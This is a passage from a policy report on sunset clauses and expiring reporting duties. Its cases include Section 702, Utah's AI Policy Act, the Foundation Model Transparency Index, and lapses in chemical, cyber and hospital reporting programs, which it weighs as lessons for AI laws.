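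The requirements have different schedules and end dates. OMB must update its guidance on AI use every two years until April 2037. The National AI Initiative, which coordinates federal research, expires in January 2031, and a center at the General Services Administration that helps agencies adopt AI was due to expire in December 2025. Congress required OMB to brief congressional committees every quarter until it had a system for checking AI contracts, and yearly after that until December 2027. The quarterly briefings gave OMB a reason to finish the system, but the briefing requirement ends on the same date whether or not the system works.

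A 2019 order requires a committee of federal officials to advise the National Council for the American Worker on AI and jobs. That council no longer exists, but GAO still had to list the requirement because nobody had revoked the order. Listing obsolete requirements makes it harder for Congress to notice when one that still applies goes unmet.

The count of 94 doesn't measure compliance, because GAO listed what agencies must do without testing whether they had done it. The best evidence in the same document is the follow-up to the 2023 audit, which made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, and the other 16 had carried out none.

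Even those four overstate the lasting progress. In 2024, the auditors closed a recommendation that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI policy, because Biden's order already contained a list of tasks and deadlines. The order's revocation six months later cancelled that list. The slow response to the other recommendations could reflect low interest, too few staff or changing instructions from the White House. OMB declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 review, as did the Office of Science and Technology Policy, though it sent written comments.

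Outside researchers have had trouble finding out what agencies have done. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have done some of the rest without leaving a public record. But legislators relying on the same records couldn't tell a late report from one that had been sent to a committee and never made public.

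Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act in December 2022 to make missing reports easier to spot. The law requires a public website for the reports that agencies owe Congress. Anyone who checks the site, including a journalist or an interest group, can notice a missing report and alert Congress, so oversight can depend less on Congress's own monitoring. But the law doesn't give committees more time to read the reports that arrive.

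### Voluntary disclosure by AI companies

Voluntary disclosure by companies gives some idea of what happens to reporting when only outside attention sustains it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal the sources of their training data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions, whose results are shown below.

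| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies and the researchers' own searches for the other 6 |

The scores seem to fit the attention cycle well, rising after the first burst of publicity and then falling. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) attributes much of the earlier rise to the request for reports. Companies used those reports to disclose previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

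The fall is harder to interpret because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the 17-point drop. The harder indicators probably explain some of the rest.

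Some of the decline was real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two. A stricter test alone is unlikely to explain such different drops.

Companies also participated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The actual decline may be smaller, since the researchers approached new companies that had never taken part. The nine companies scored in both years all prepared reports in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025.

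Of the cases here, this one is the closest to an example of fading attention, though the evidence is mixed. Writer and IBM instead improved strongly, and IBM's score of 95 was the highest in any edition. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers may ask for such information before they buy, so a company would have a reason to keep disclosing it after journalists lose interest. Large AI companies ranked close together in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one.

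### A cyber reporting law still waiting for its rule

In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. The act requires organizations that run essential services, such as hospitals and communications networks, to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. More than four and a half years later, these organizations still don't have to report anything under the act, because the duties begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule.

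CISA proposed its incident reporting rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency missed that deadline and then a target of May 2026. It also missed a third target, September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

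Much of the delay comes from a disagreement about what counts as an incident. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) sets out the proposed definition. An organization would have to report an incident that caused any one of the following: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. Words such as "substantial" and "serious" leave much to judgment, and an organization would have only three days to report.

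A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), lists industry complaints that the definition would flood the agency with minor incidents and that the rule covered too many companies. One security executive told Poireault that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply. Many already report to other regulators and wanted the new rule to match their existing duties. In response, the agency planned another round of public meetings for spring 2026.

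Staffing and funding problems added to the delay. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding pushed back those meetings (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026).

Fading attention explains much less. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The agency introduced a more detailed form for incident reports in November. If anything, the rule attracted too much attention from the organizations it would cover. Congress had left the agency to settle the hardest question, what to report, after the law passed, which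 gave opponents a second chance to argue about it.

AI legislation could run into the same difficulty. Khan (2026) drew the comparison in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal AI law. The proposals use the phrase "critical safety incident" without settling what it covers. Regulators have much less experience with loss of control of an AI model than with cyberattacks, which had been familiar for decades when Congress passed the 2022 act. Khan also notes that experts have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control.

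The cyber law also shows that a short sunset can be a poor fit for a duty that depends on a later rule. With a three-year limit like the one in the June 2026 draft, the act would have expired in March 2025, seven months before the agency's legal deadline for the final rule. The agency could have been on schedule and still had no mandatory company reports to show when the act came up for renewal.

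## How legislatures decide whether to renew

An end date forces legislators to make a decision they could otherwise avoid. As the date approaches, the responsible committees hold hearings and draft a renewal bill. Factions bargain over its terms, and party leaders often look for a must-pass bill to attach it to. The law then receives a full renewal or a short extension that restarts the bargaining, or it lapses.

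### Committees return to the subject

Attention that fades after a law passes tends to recover before the law expires. In *Authorizing Policy* (2004), the political scientist Thad Hall argued that Congress uses short authorizations to schedule its own oversight. A committee that must renew a program every few years has a reason to hold hearings on it, and the agency has a reason to cooperate because the committee is about to rewrite its law.

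In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson similarly found that expiring laws account for much of the work of congressional committees, because members of both parties expect voters to blame them if an important program stops. That fear is strongest for programs that pay for things like roads or farm support. Few voters would notice if an AI reporting requirement lapsed, so committees might be less likely to revisit it before it expires.

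### How an end date strengthens a minority

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. When a reporting duty has an expiration date, its supporters must find those votes to renew it, whereas a permanent duty stays in force unless its opponents find them to repeal it. Suppose 55 senators support the duty and 45 oppose it. The opponents are 15 votes short of repealing a permanent duty, but if the duty is about to expire, the supporters are five votes short of renewing it, and it lapses.

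The 45 opponents may prefer to trade their votes for a weaker duty. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled such bargains in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, one side makes a proposal that the other can only accept or reject. The worse rejection would be for the responding side, the more the proposer can demand.

For example, the strictness of a reporting duty might range from 0, meaning no duty, to 100. The senator with the deciding vote prefers the current level of 60 and likes other levels less the further they are from it. A committee chair proposes cutting the level to 20. If the current law is permanent, the senator votes no and the level stays at 60. If the law is expiring, a no vote lets the level fall to 0, so the senator accepts 20 because it is closer to 60.

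A chair who wanted a level of 100 could use the same threat, since 100 is also 40 points from 60. An end date can therefore help whoever drafts the renewal move the law far in either direction. However, someone who would be happy to see the duty end can hold out for almost anything, while holding out for a stricter duty risks losing it altogether.

A single senator can make a law lapse by delaying its renewal, but only when the law is close to expiring. The Senate can pass a bill within minutes by unanimous consent, but one objection forces its leaders into a procedure that can take several days. In May 2015, with parts of the Patriot Act about to expire, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to even brief extensions, and the provisions lapsed on June 1. Congress restored most of them the next day in a law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

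### Section 702 from 2008 to 2024

The longest test of this bargaining in US technology law is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the main dispute has been whether officials should need a warrant to search for the Americans' messages. Section 702 gave the government a power rather than a reporting duty, but Congress has had to renew it repeatedly.

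| When Congress acted | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | December 2012 | Created the program |
| December 2012 | December 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | December 2023 | The FBI needed a court order to read Americans' messages in some ordinary criminal investigations |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | The FBI lost most of its power to search only for evidence of a crime, and more kinds of companies had to assist |
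| April 17, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | None |
| April 30, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | None |

The first renewal was easy, partly because the public knew little about the program. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013, each long renewal added some new limit. Opponents also won a shorter term in 2024. That April, 19 House Republicans joined Democrats to block debate on a renewal bill, according to the technology news site TechYes (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson then offered a version that lasted two years instead of five.

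Reformers never won the warrant requirement, although a House amendment to add it failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. That year's renewal also required more kinds of companies to help with surveillance. As in the model, the deadline helped both those who wanted a stronger program and those who wanted a more limited one.

Congress passed the December 2023 extension as part of the annual defense authorization bill. The Senate voted separately on the extension, but House members who opposed it could vote against it only by voting against the whole defense bill. Attaching an extension to a must-pass bill can keep an expiring law in force, but it also removes much of the separate debate that the end date was meant to prompt.

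### The lapse of June 2026

Congress had two years to prepare for the next deadline, April 20, 2026. In late March, lawmakers left for a two-week recess without an agreement, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026) reported. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension.

House leaders tried to renew a U.S. surveillance program for five years, then for the 18 months the president wanted, and lost both votes. About 20 Republicans had joined most Democrats to block the longer renewal, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*. Shortly after 2 a.m. on April 17, the House settled for a 10-day extension. The Republican holdouts had asked for votes on adding privacy limits to any long extension (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize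 a long-term extension* (2026)).

On April 29, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) describes its main concessions as heavier criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI explain in writing its searches for Americans' information. TechYes reported that the bill also included an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. The Senate declined to take up the bill.

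With hours left on April 30, the Senate passed another extension, this one for about six weeks, by unanimous consent, which meant any senator could have blocked it. Before the vote, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the program, read out a letter in which the leaders of the intelligence committee asked the administration to publish a secret court opinion on Section 702 within 15 days. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) presented the letter as part of the bargain. The letter could not compel publication, and more than seven weeks later the opinion still did not appear to be public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

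Democratic support for the next renewal attempt collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage official and political ally, as temporary head of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On June 5, seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a procedural vote in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On June 11, the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198 (Del Valle, *A warrantless wiretap law is about to expire*, 2026). Members then left for a recess, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

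The surveillance continued anyway, because the special court that oversees the program had approved it for another year in March, and under an earlier law such approvals outlast the statute. The agencies can use this one until March 17, 2027. That made it less risky to vote no. The Brennan Center, which wants stronger privacy protections, told members they did not have to accept a weak bill out of fear that surveillance would stop. Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, agreed that safeguards existed but called it "a dangerous assumption" that the program would run seamlessly without the statute (News From The States).

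The delay also moved the decision past an election. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Sledge reports that two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress begins. Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them. Congress could attach the renewal to the defense bill again. Advocacy groups have asked it not to, and the question was still open as of November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

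The law lapsed even though the president, the intelligence agencies and leading members of both parties wanted some form of renewal. An AI reporting duty would probably have weaker support. If its sponsors had to resist unrelated demands every few weeks, they might accept a much narrower duty to end the bargaining.

### Expired programs that still get money

Congress also lets many end dates pass with little effect. An authorization of appropriations is a law that sets a recommended spending level for a program, often for a fixed number of years. When it expires, the separate law that created the program usually stays in force, and Congress can keep funding the program.

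The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026. The office matched 512 of them to $494 billion in funding for that year. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire before the year ended.

The number of expired authorizations has grown by about 31 percent since fiscal year 2023, when the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* listed 1,108. About 44 percent of those on the 2022 list had expired more than 10 years earlier, according to ExecutiveGov. House and Senate rules can restrict funding without a current authorization, but members often waive them.

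This habit keeps programs running but weakens the committees that Hall described. A deadline gives a committee little leverage if everyone expects the money to continue. The hearings may then never take place, because an agency that can count on its budget has less need for a new law.

Under the June 2026 draft, Congress could have kept funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after its authorization expired. But that funding would not have required companies to keep filing reports once their reporting duties had ended.

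### Renewals that became routine

US presidents can easily extend national emergencies each year. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. President Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and each of his successors has continued it. By early 2019, presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the act, and 31 were still in force.

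The act also required each chamber of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency. Congress ignored this requirement for decades. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A president can continue an emergency just by issuing a notice, and ending it against his wishes takes two thirds of both chambers.

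Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could renew emergency orders alone, but would have to make a new finding each time. Experience with national emergencies suggests that these findings could become a formality unless a court or Congress examines them.

Britain required Parliament to vote on each renewal, and renewals became routine there too. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. A new version in 1976 required yearly renewal, and Parliament kept renewing the powers in some form until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

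Members of Parliament debated each renewal briefly, and they could accept or reject the government's order but not amend it. From the early 1980s, the Labour opposition regularly voted against renewal and lost because the government had a majority. The same arguments came up every year. Lord Jellicoe's official review in 1983 recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title because the words no longer described the act.

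Most of the important changes came when the government introduced a new bill, as it did in 1984 after Jellicoe's review. Members could amend a bill, and they had a detailed study to work from. Yearly renewal was still useful in 1998, when it let a Labour government drop the power to exclude people without passing a repeal, while renewing the rest of the act. But that decision came only after a change of government.

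A short interval doesn't guarantee a serious review. Section 702 came up for long-term renewal every two to six years, yet its renewals brought more bargaining than the yearly British votes. British governments could pass a renewal with their own majority, while American leaders needed votes from legislators who wanted something in return.

### What state sunset commissions achieved

Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977, a year after Colorado, and created a permanent Sunset Advisory Commission to carry it out. Ten legislators and two members of the public sit on the commission, which has its own staff. It reviews each of about 130 agencies, usually once every 12 years, or roughly 20 agencies in each two-year legislative cycle.

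An agency first submits a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then study the agency for several months and publish recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing and votes on what to propose. The legislature must pass a bill to keep the agency, and that bill usually includes the proposed changes. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to close.

Texas abolished close to 60 agencies in the three decades to about 2009. The commission estimated that its reviews since 1982 had saved around $780 million and cost about $29 million, a return of $27 for each dollar spent. These figures may be generous, since they are the commission's own and include projected savings. Most agencies survived with changes. The commission says the legislature has adopted about 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001. In practice, the threat of abolition mainly gives the legislature a regular occasion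 to amend the laws that govern its agencies.

Even this well-staffed system lets a few politicians hold up an agency's renewal to get something else they want. In 2017, the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four boards that license mental health workers were due to expire, though nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors. Conservative House members delayed a bill to extend the boards until it was too late to pass it. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who controlled the Senate's agenda, then held back a similar bill to force a special session on other matters, including limits on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators extended the boards but did not pass the bathroom bill.

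Other states found that the reviews took too much work for what they achieved. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience, reported that reviews took a great deal of staff and legislative time but that states abolished few important agencies. Reviewers often had no clear standard for judging whether an agency worked. Few members of the public came to the hearings, while the agencies and the trades they regulated lobbied hard. North Carolina repealed its law in 1981.

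The Texas commission has lasted partly because it has permanent staff and spreads its reviews over many years. A legislature that has no such office and plans to review an AI law in the law's final months would have to rely largely on what the regulator and the companies told it.

### Utah's AI Policy Act

Utah has already decided whether to renew one AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, with a repeal date one year later. The act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", a program for studying AI and how to regulate it. The office can also sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for a company testing an AI product. The office must report its findings and recommendations to a legislative committee each year.

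Before the first renewal, the legislature had little evidence about how the act was working. In its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), the Utah Office of AI Policy told legislators that it had hired staff, surveyed licensed professionals and signed one agreement to relax rules for ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot. Much of the report proposed new legislation on AI in mental health. The office did not evaluate whether the act had helped consumers or businesses, which would have been difficult after about seven months.

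State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored the original act, introduced a renewal bill on February 24, 2025. The legislature finished with it by March 7, according to LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0332* (2025). The bill, the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved the repeal date from May 1, 2025, to July 1, 2027, and changed nothing else in the law, so it set no new goals for the office and required no evaluation before the next deadline.

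Cullimore made his substantive changes in another bill that session. He had concluded that the 2024 rules on telling customers when they were dealing with AI went too far and burdened small businesses (The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses* (2025)). The new bill requires a business to disclose its use of AI if a customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must disclose it even if no one asks, but only in "high-risk" uses, such as giving medical or financial advice (LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0226* (2025)). The bill also contained the same new repeal date, so the act would have survived even if the shorter bill had failed.

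The legislature put the narrower disclosure duties in a chapter of the state code that has no repeal date. If the AI Policy Act expires in 2027, businesses will still have to disclose their use of AI to customers, but the office that studies the technology and reports to legislators will lose its legal basis.

In 2026, legislators revised the act again but did not change the date. The Utah State Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) requires the office to include its agreements with companies in the annual report, and removes a duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes of their participation. The office must still report on the laboratory's outcomes, but legislators may find those outcomes harder to judge without the benchmarks.

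The amendments also allow an agreement to last up to three years, including extensions, so one signed in June 2026 could run until June 2029, almost two years after the act is due to expire. The act does not specify what would happen to the company's permission, or to the reports it owes the office, if the office closed before the agreement ended.

Utah has a formal process for reviewing expiring laws, but it does not require a review of the AI Policy Act. The Utah State Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), prepared by legislative staff in April 2026, lists the provisions due to end between April 2027 and April 2028. Staff recommended that committees review dozens of them, including an advisory council on elk farming and a rule that lets motorcycles pass between lanes of stopped cars, but listed the AI Policy Act under "Provisions Repealed Without Review". A committee could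 still choose to study the act. It will end on July 1, 2027, unless legislators extend it again in their 2027 session.

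## What stops when a reporting law lapses

When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the surveillance continued because a court had already approved another year of it. Few reporting laws have a similar backup, so after most of them lapse, the work they required continues only if someone is able and willing to do it without the law.

Laws on chemical security, cybersecurity, hospitals, online child protection and reports to Congress have all lapsed since 2000. Comparing the same measurements before, during and after each lapse would be ideal, but it is seldom possible because a lapse often ends the measurements too, and budgets or staffing may change at the same time.

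### Chemical plants without inspections

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal program that began in 2007, aimed to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that held them. Companies had to report large holdings of any of more than 300 listed chemicals to the government, and officials used these reports to identify high-risk facilities. By 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were considered high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit. These facilities had to write a security plan, meet 18 standards and let in inspectors about every two years.

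The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 that week to renew it, but the Senate left for its summer recess without acting. Senator Rand Paul wanted to attach a bill against duplicate federal programs. He told Axios that every company had a "self-incentive" to protect hazardous chemicals (*So long CFATS for now*, 2023).

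Compulsory inspections stopped at once. The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that they could no longer process companies' reports and had switched to a voluntary program. Murray (2023), who led chemical security at CISA, the agency that ran the program, counted the missed work after four months in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Inspectors had been visiting 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them, so in four months they missed about 640 visits, over 200 of which would probably have found gaps. Murray also estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in that time, and CISA no longer had an accurate picture of where such chemicals were.

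CISA had also been checking about 9,000 workers' names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. Murray estimated that companies had since had to decide whether to trust about 36,000 people without this check, and that CISA would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist by then.

Later figures make that plausible but not certain. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the program had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or one in roughly 38,000. At that rate, 36,000 names would produce about one match, with a 61 percent chance of at least one. Counting by time instead gives one match every seven months and a 43 percent chance of at least one in four months. If these rates had continued until December 2026, CISA would have missed between six and nine matches, though a match doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack.

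Congress had not restored the program when GAO reported in September 2026, and CISA had not assessed how the lapse affected security. GAO considered using old inspection data to assess this, but CISA no longer kept the data in a reliable form, so GAO interviewed officials, industry representatives and six companies. The officials and the companies agreed that the loss of watchlist checks was the most serious problem. Those checks had cost about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns.

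Paul's argument may well hold for fences and locks, which companies can buy for themselves, but it doesn't work for the watchlist, which they can't access. It is also hard to tell how many companies have cut back on guards or alarms since 2023, because the inspectors who would have noticed no longer visit.

In September 2024, 14 months after the program's legal authority lapsed, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security, nearly as many as its budget allowed. A year later it had 52, after the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce. A legal duty to inspect might have protected some of those jobs, though the cuts also hit agencies whose legal duties were still in force.

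Companies told GAO that they had lost contacts at CISA who knew their plants well and with whom they could discuss weaknesses candidly. When an illegal campfire spread to one company's perimeter fence, its CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters and the railroad that owned the land next door. If Congress revived the program now, CISA could start checking names again fairly soon, but rebuilding those relationships would take much longer.

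### Legal protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages but doesn't require companies to share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government and each other. In return, it protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims and exempts the information they share from public disclosure laws. A lapse removes these protections but doesn't forbid sharing.

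Congress gave the act a ten-year term. Since that term ended, Congress has renewed the act for short periods, partly because Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a longer extension.

| Period | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force for the original term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
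| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

Each extension came in a spending law. The bill that ended the shutdown also ended the first lapse, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) notes. The February 2026 law applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that shared information during either gap was therefore protected, although it couldn't have counted on that at the time.

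A stopgap funding bill set the latest end date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries then asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, November 2026). On December 8, House members introduced a spending bill with a much shorter extension, to March 19, 2027 (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

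Before the first lapse, supporters of the act predicted that sharing would collapse. Emily Park, a Democratic Senate staffer, suggested it might fall by 80 to 90 percent. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, expected corporate lawyers to take over the decision to share from security chiefs and stop most of the sharing. CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* reported both predictions, along with doubts about them, and noted that some of the organizations giving warnings benefited from the act.

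Accounts from during and after the lapse describe a much milder effect. The cybersecurity company Halcyon told the trade news site MeriTalk that it would keep sharing as if the protections were still in place, because it expected Congress to renew them. A former senior CISA official told the site that there would be no immediate disruption. A year later, Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

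These are impressions rather than counts of the threats companies shared. Daniel's members had joined an organization set up for sharing, so they were unlikely to be the first to stop. The protections were also missing for only about six and a half weeks of the year he was describing.

Even with a careful count, it would be hard to tell whether a lapse had reduced sharing. The think tank American Security Project points out that sharing through the government's automated system fell by 96 percent from 2020 to 2022, when the act was fully in force, because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The first lapse began on the same night as the shutdown, so a drop in October 2025 could have come from the absence of federal staff as easily as from lawyers' concerns about sharing. Daniel noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, but he blamed cuts in money and staff.

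The government's sharing system kept running because it didn't depend on the act. The Department of Homeland Security said it would preserve the platform during the lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the department had started work on the technology under other laws. But it also warns that companies might become less willing to share if the act's protections expired.

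What happened in 2025 doesn't disprove that warning. Halcyon kept sharing because it correctly expected a renewal. If Congress had repealed the act, the company's lawyers would have had to plan for years without protection and might have decided differently.

Repeated short extensions also cause problems. Daniel told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share information or from sharing more. The act also hasn't been updated, so its definitions date from 2015 and don't mention AI. Daniel wanted Congress to add newer threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He thought Congress should renew the act unchanged for a few years to give legislators time to update it properly.

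### Six months of optional hospital reports

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government required hospitals to report their COVID-19 patients and available beds. The requirement covered dozens of items at about 6,000 hospitals, many of them already overwhelmed, and compliance did not become nearly universal until December 2020 at the earliest, according to *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*. *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates* reports that in the median state, more than 90 percent of hospitals kept reporting through December 2023.

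Hospitals' duty to report COVID-19 data ended on April 30, 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept its reporting system open and strongly encouraged hospitals to continue, as CDC's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024) shows. Reporting became compulsory again on November 1. According to CDC's *HRD Protocol*, hospitals had to send weekly figures on COVID-19, influenza, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and hospital beds.

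The duty returned quickly because no legislature had to vote. It was one of the conditions that hospitals must meet to treat patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The agency that runs Medicare wrote a new condition itself in August 2024, a power that CISA did not have over chemical plants.

A gap in reporting can make an epidemic appear to shrink. Suppose hospitals report 9,000 admissions in one week. If half of those hospitals stop reporting, the total falls to about 4,500 even though just as many people are sick. Analysts can scale the total back up, but this works only if the hospitals that still report are similar to those that stopped.

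Nursing home reporting gives a rough idea of how many facilities report when they don't have to. Federal rules required nursing homes to report COVID-19 vaccinations, but reporting influenza and RSV vaccinations was voluntary. They sent all three kinds of reports to the CDC system that hospitals used. *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and Updated COVID-19 Vaccines* and its successor a year later, *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Vaccines*, counted the nursing homes that reported each kind of vaccination.

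| Nursing homes reporting vaccinations | December 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (compulsory) | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Influenza (voluntary) | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| RSV (voluntary) | 19.4% | 51.8% |

The difference is large, even though homes already filing the compulsory report could have added the other two with little extra effort. The voluntary reports became much more common within a year, possibly because regulators had by then moved to make them compulsory from January 2025 and some homes started early.

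Hospitals might have done better than nursing homes because they already had years of practice and reporting software in place. Nursing homes had never had to report the voluntary items, so they had no routine for reporting them. Still, the figures make it doubtful that encouragement alone would keep nine in ten hospitals reporting.

Incomplete data can still be useful. The nursing homes that reported voluntarily were similar to the rest in region, size and the social vulnerability of the surrounding area, although they could have differed in how many residents they vaccinated. For hospitals, CDC had a separate network that tracked COVID-19 admissions in selected areas. *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information* used that network to estimate national rates, then checked the estimates against the compulsory reports. During the gap, researchers could still produce such estimates, but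 they no longer had the nearly complete count needed to check them.

The gap fell between two winter flu seasons but included that summer's COVID-19 wave. When the reporting requirement returned in November, it applied to the weeks ahead. Hospitals could in principle look up their summer admissions in patient records, but a count of free beds is mainly useful on the day a patient needs a bed.

### Scanning for child abuse images in Europe

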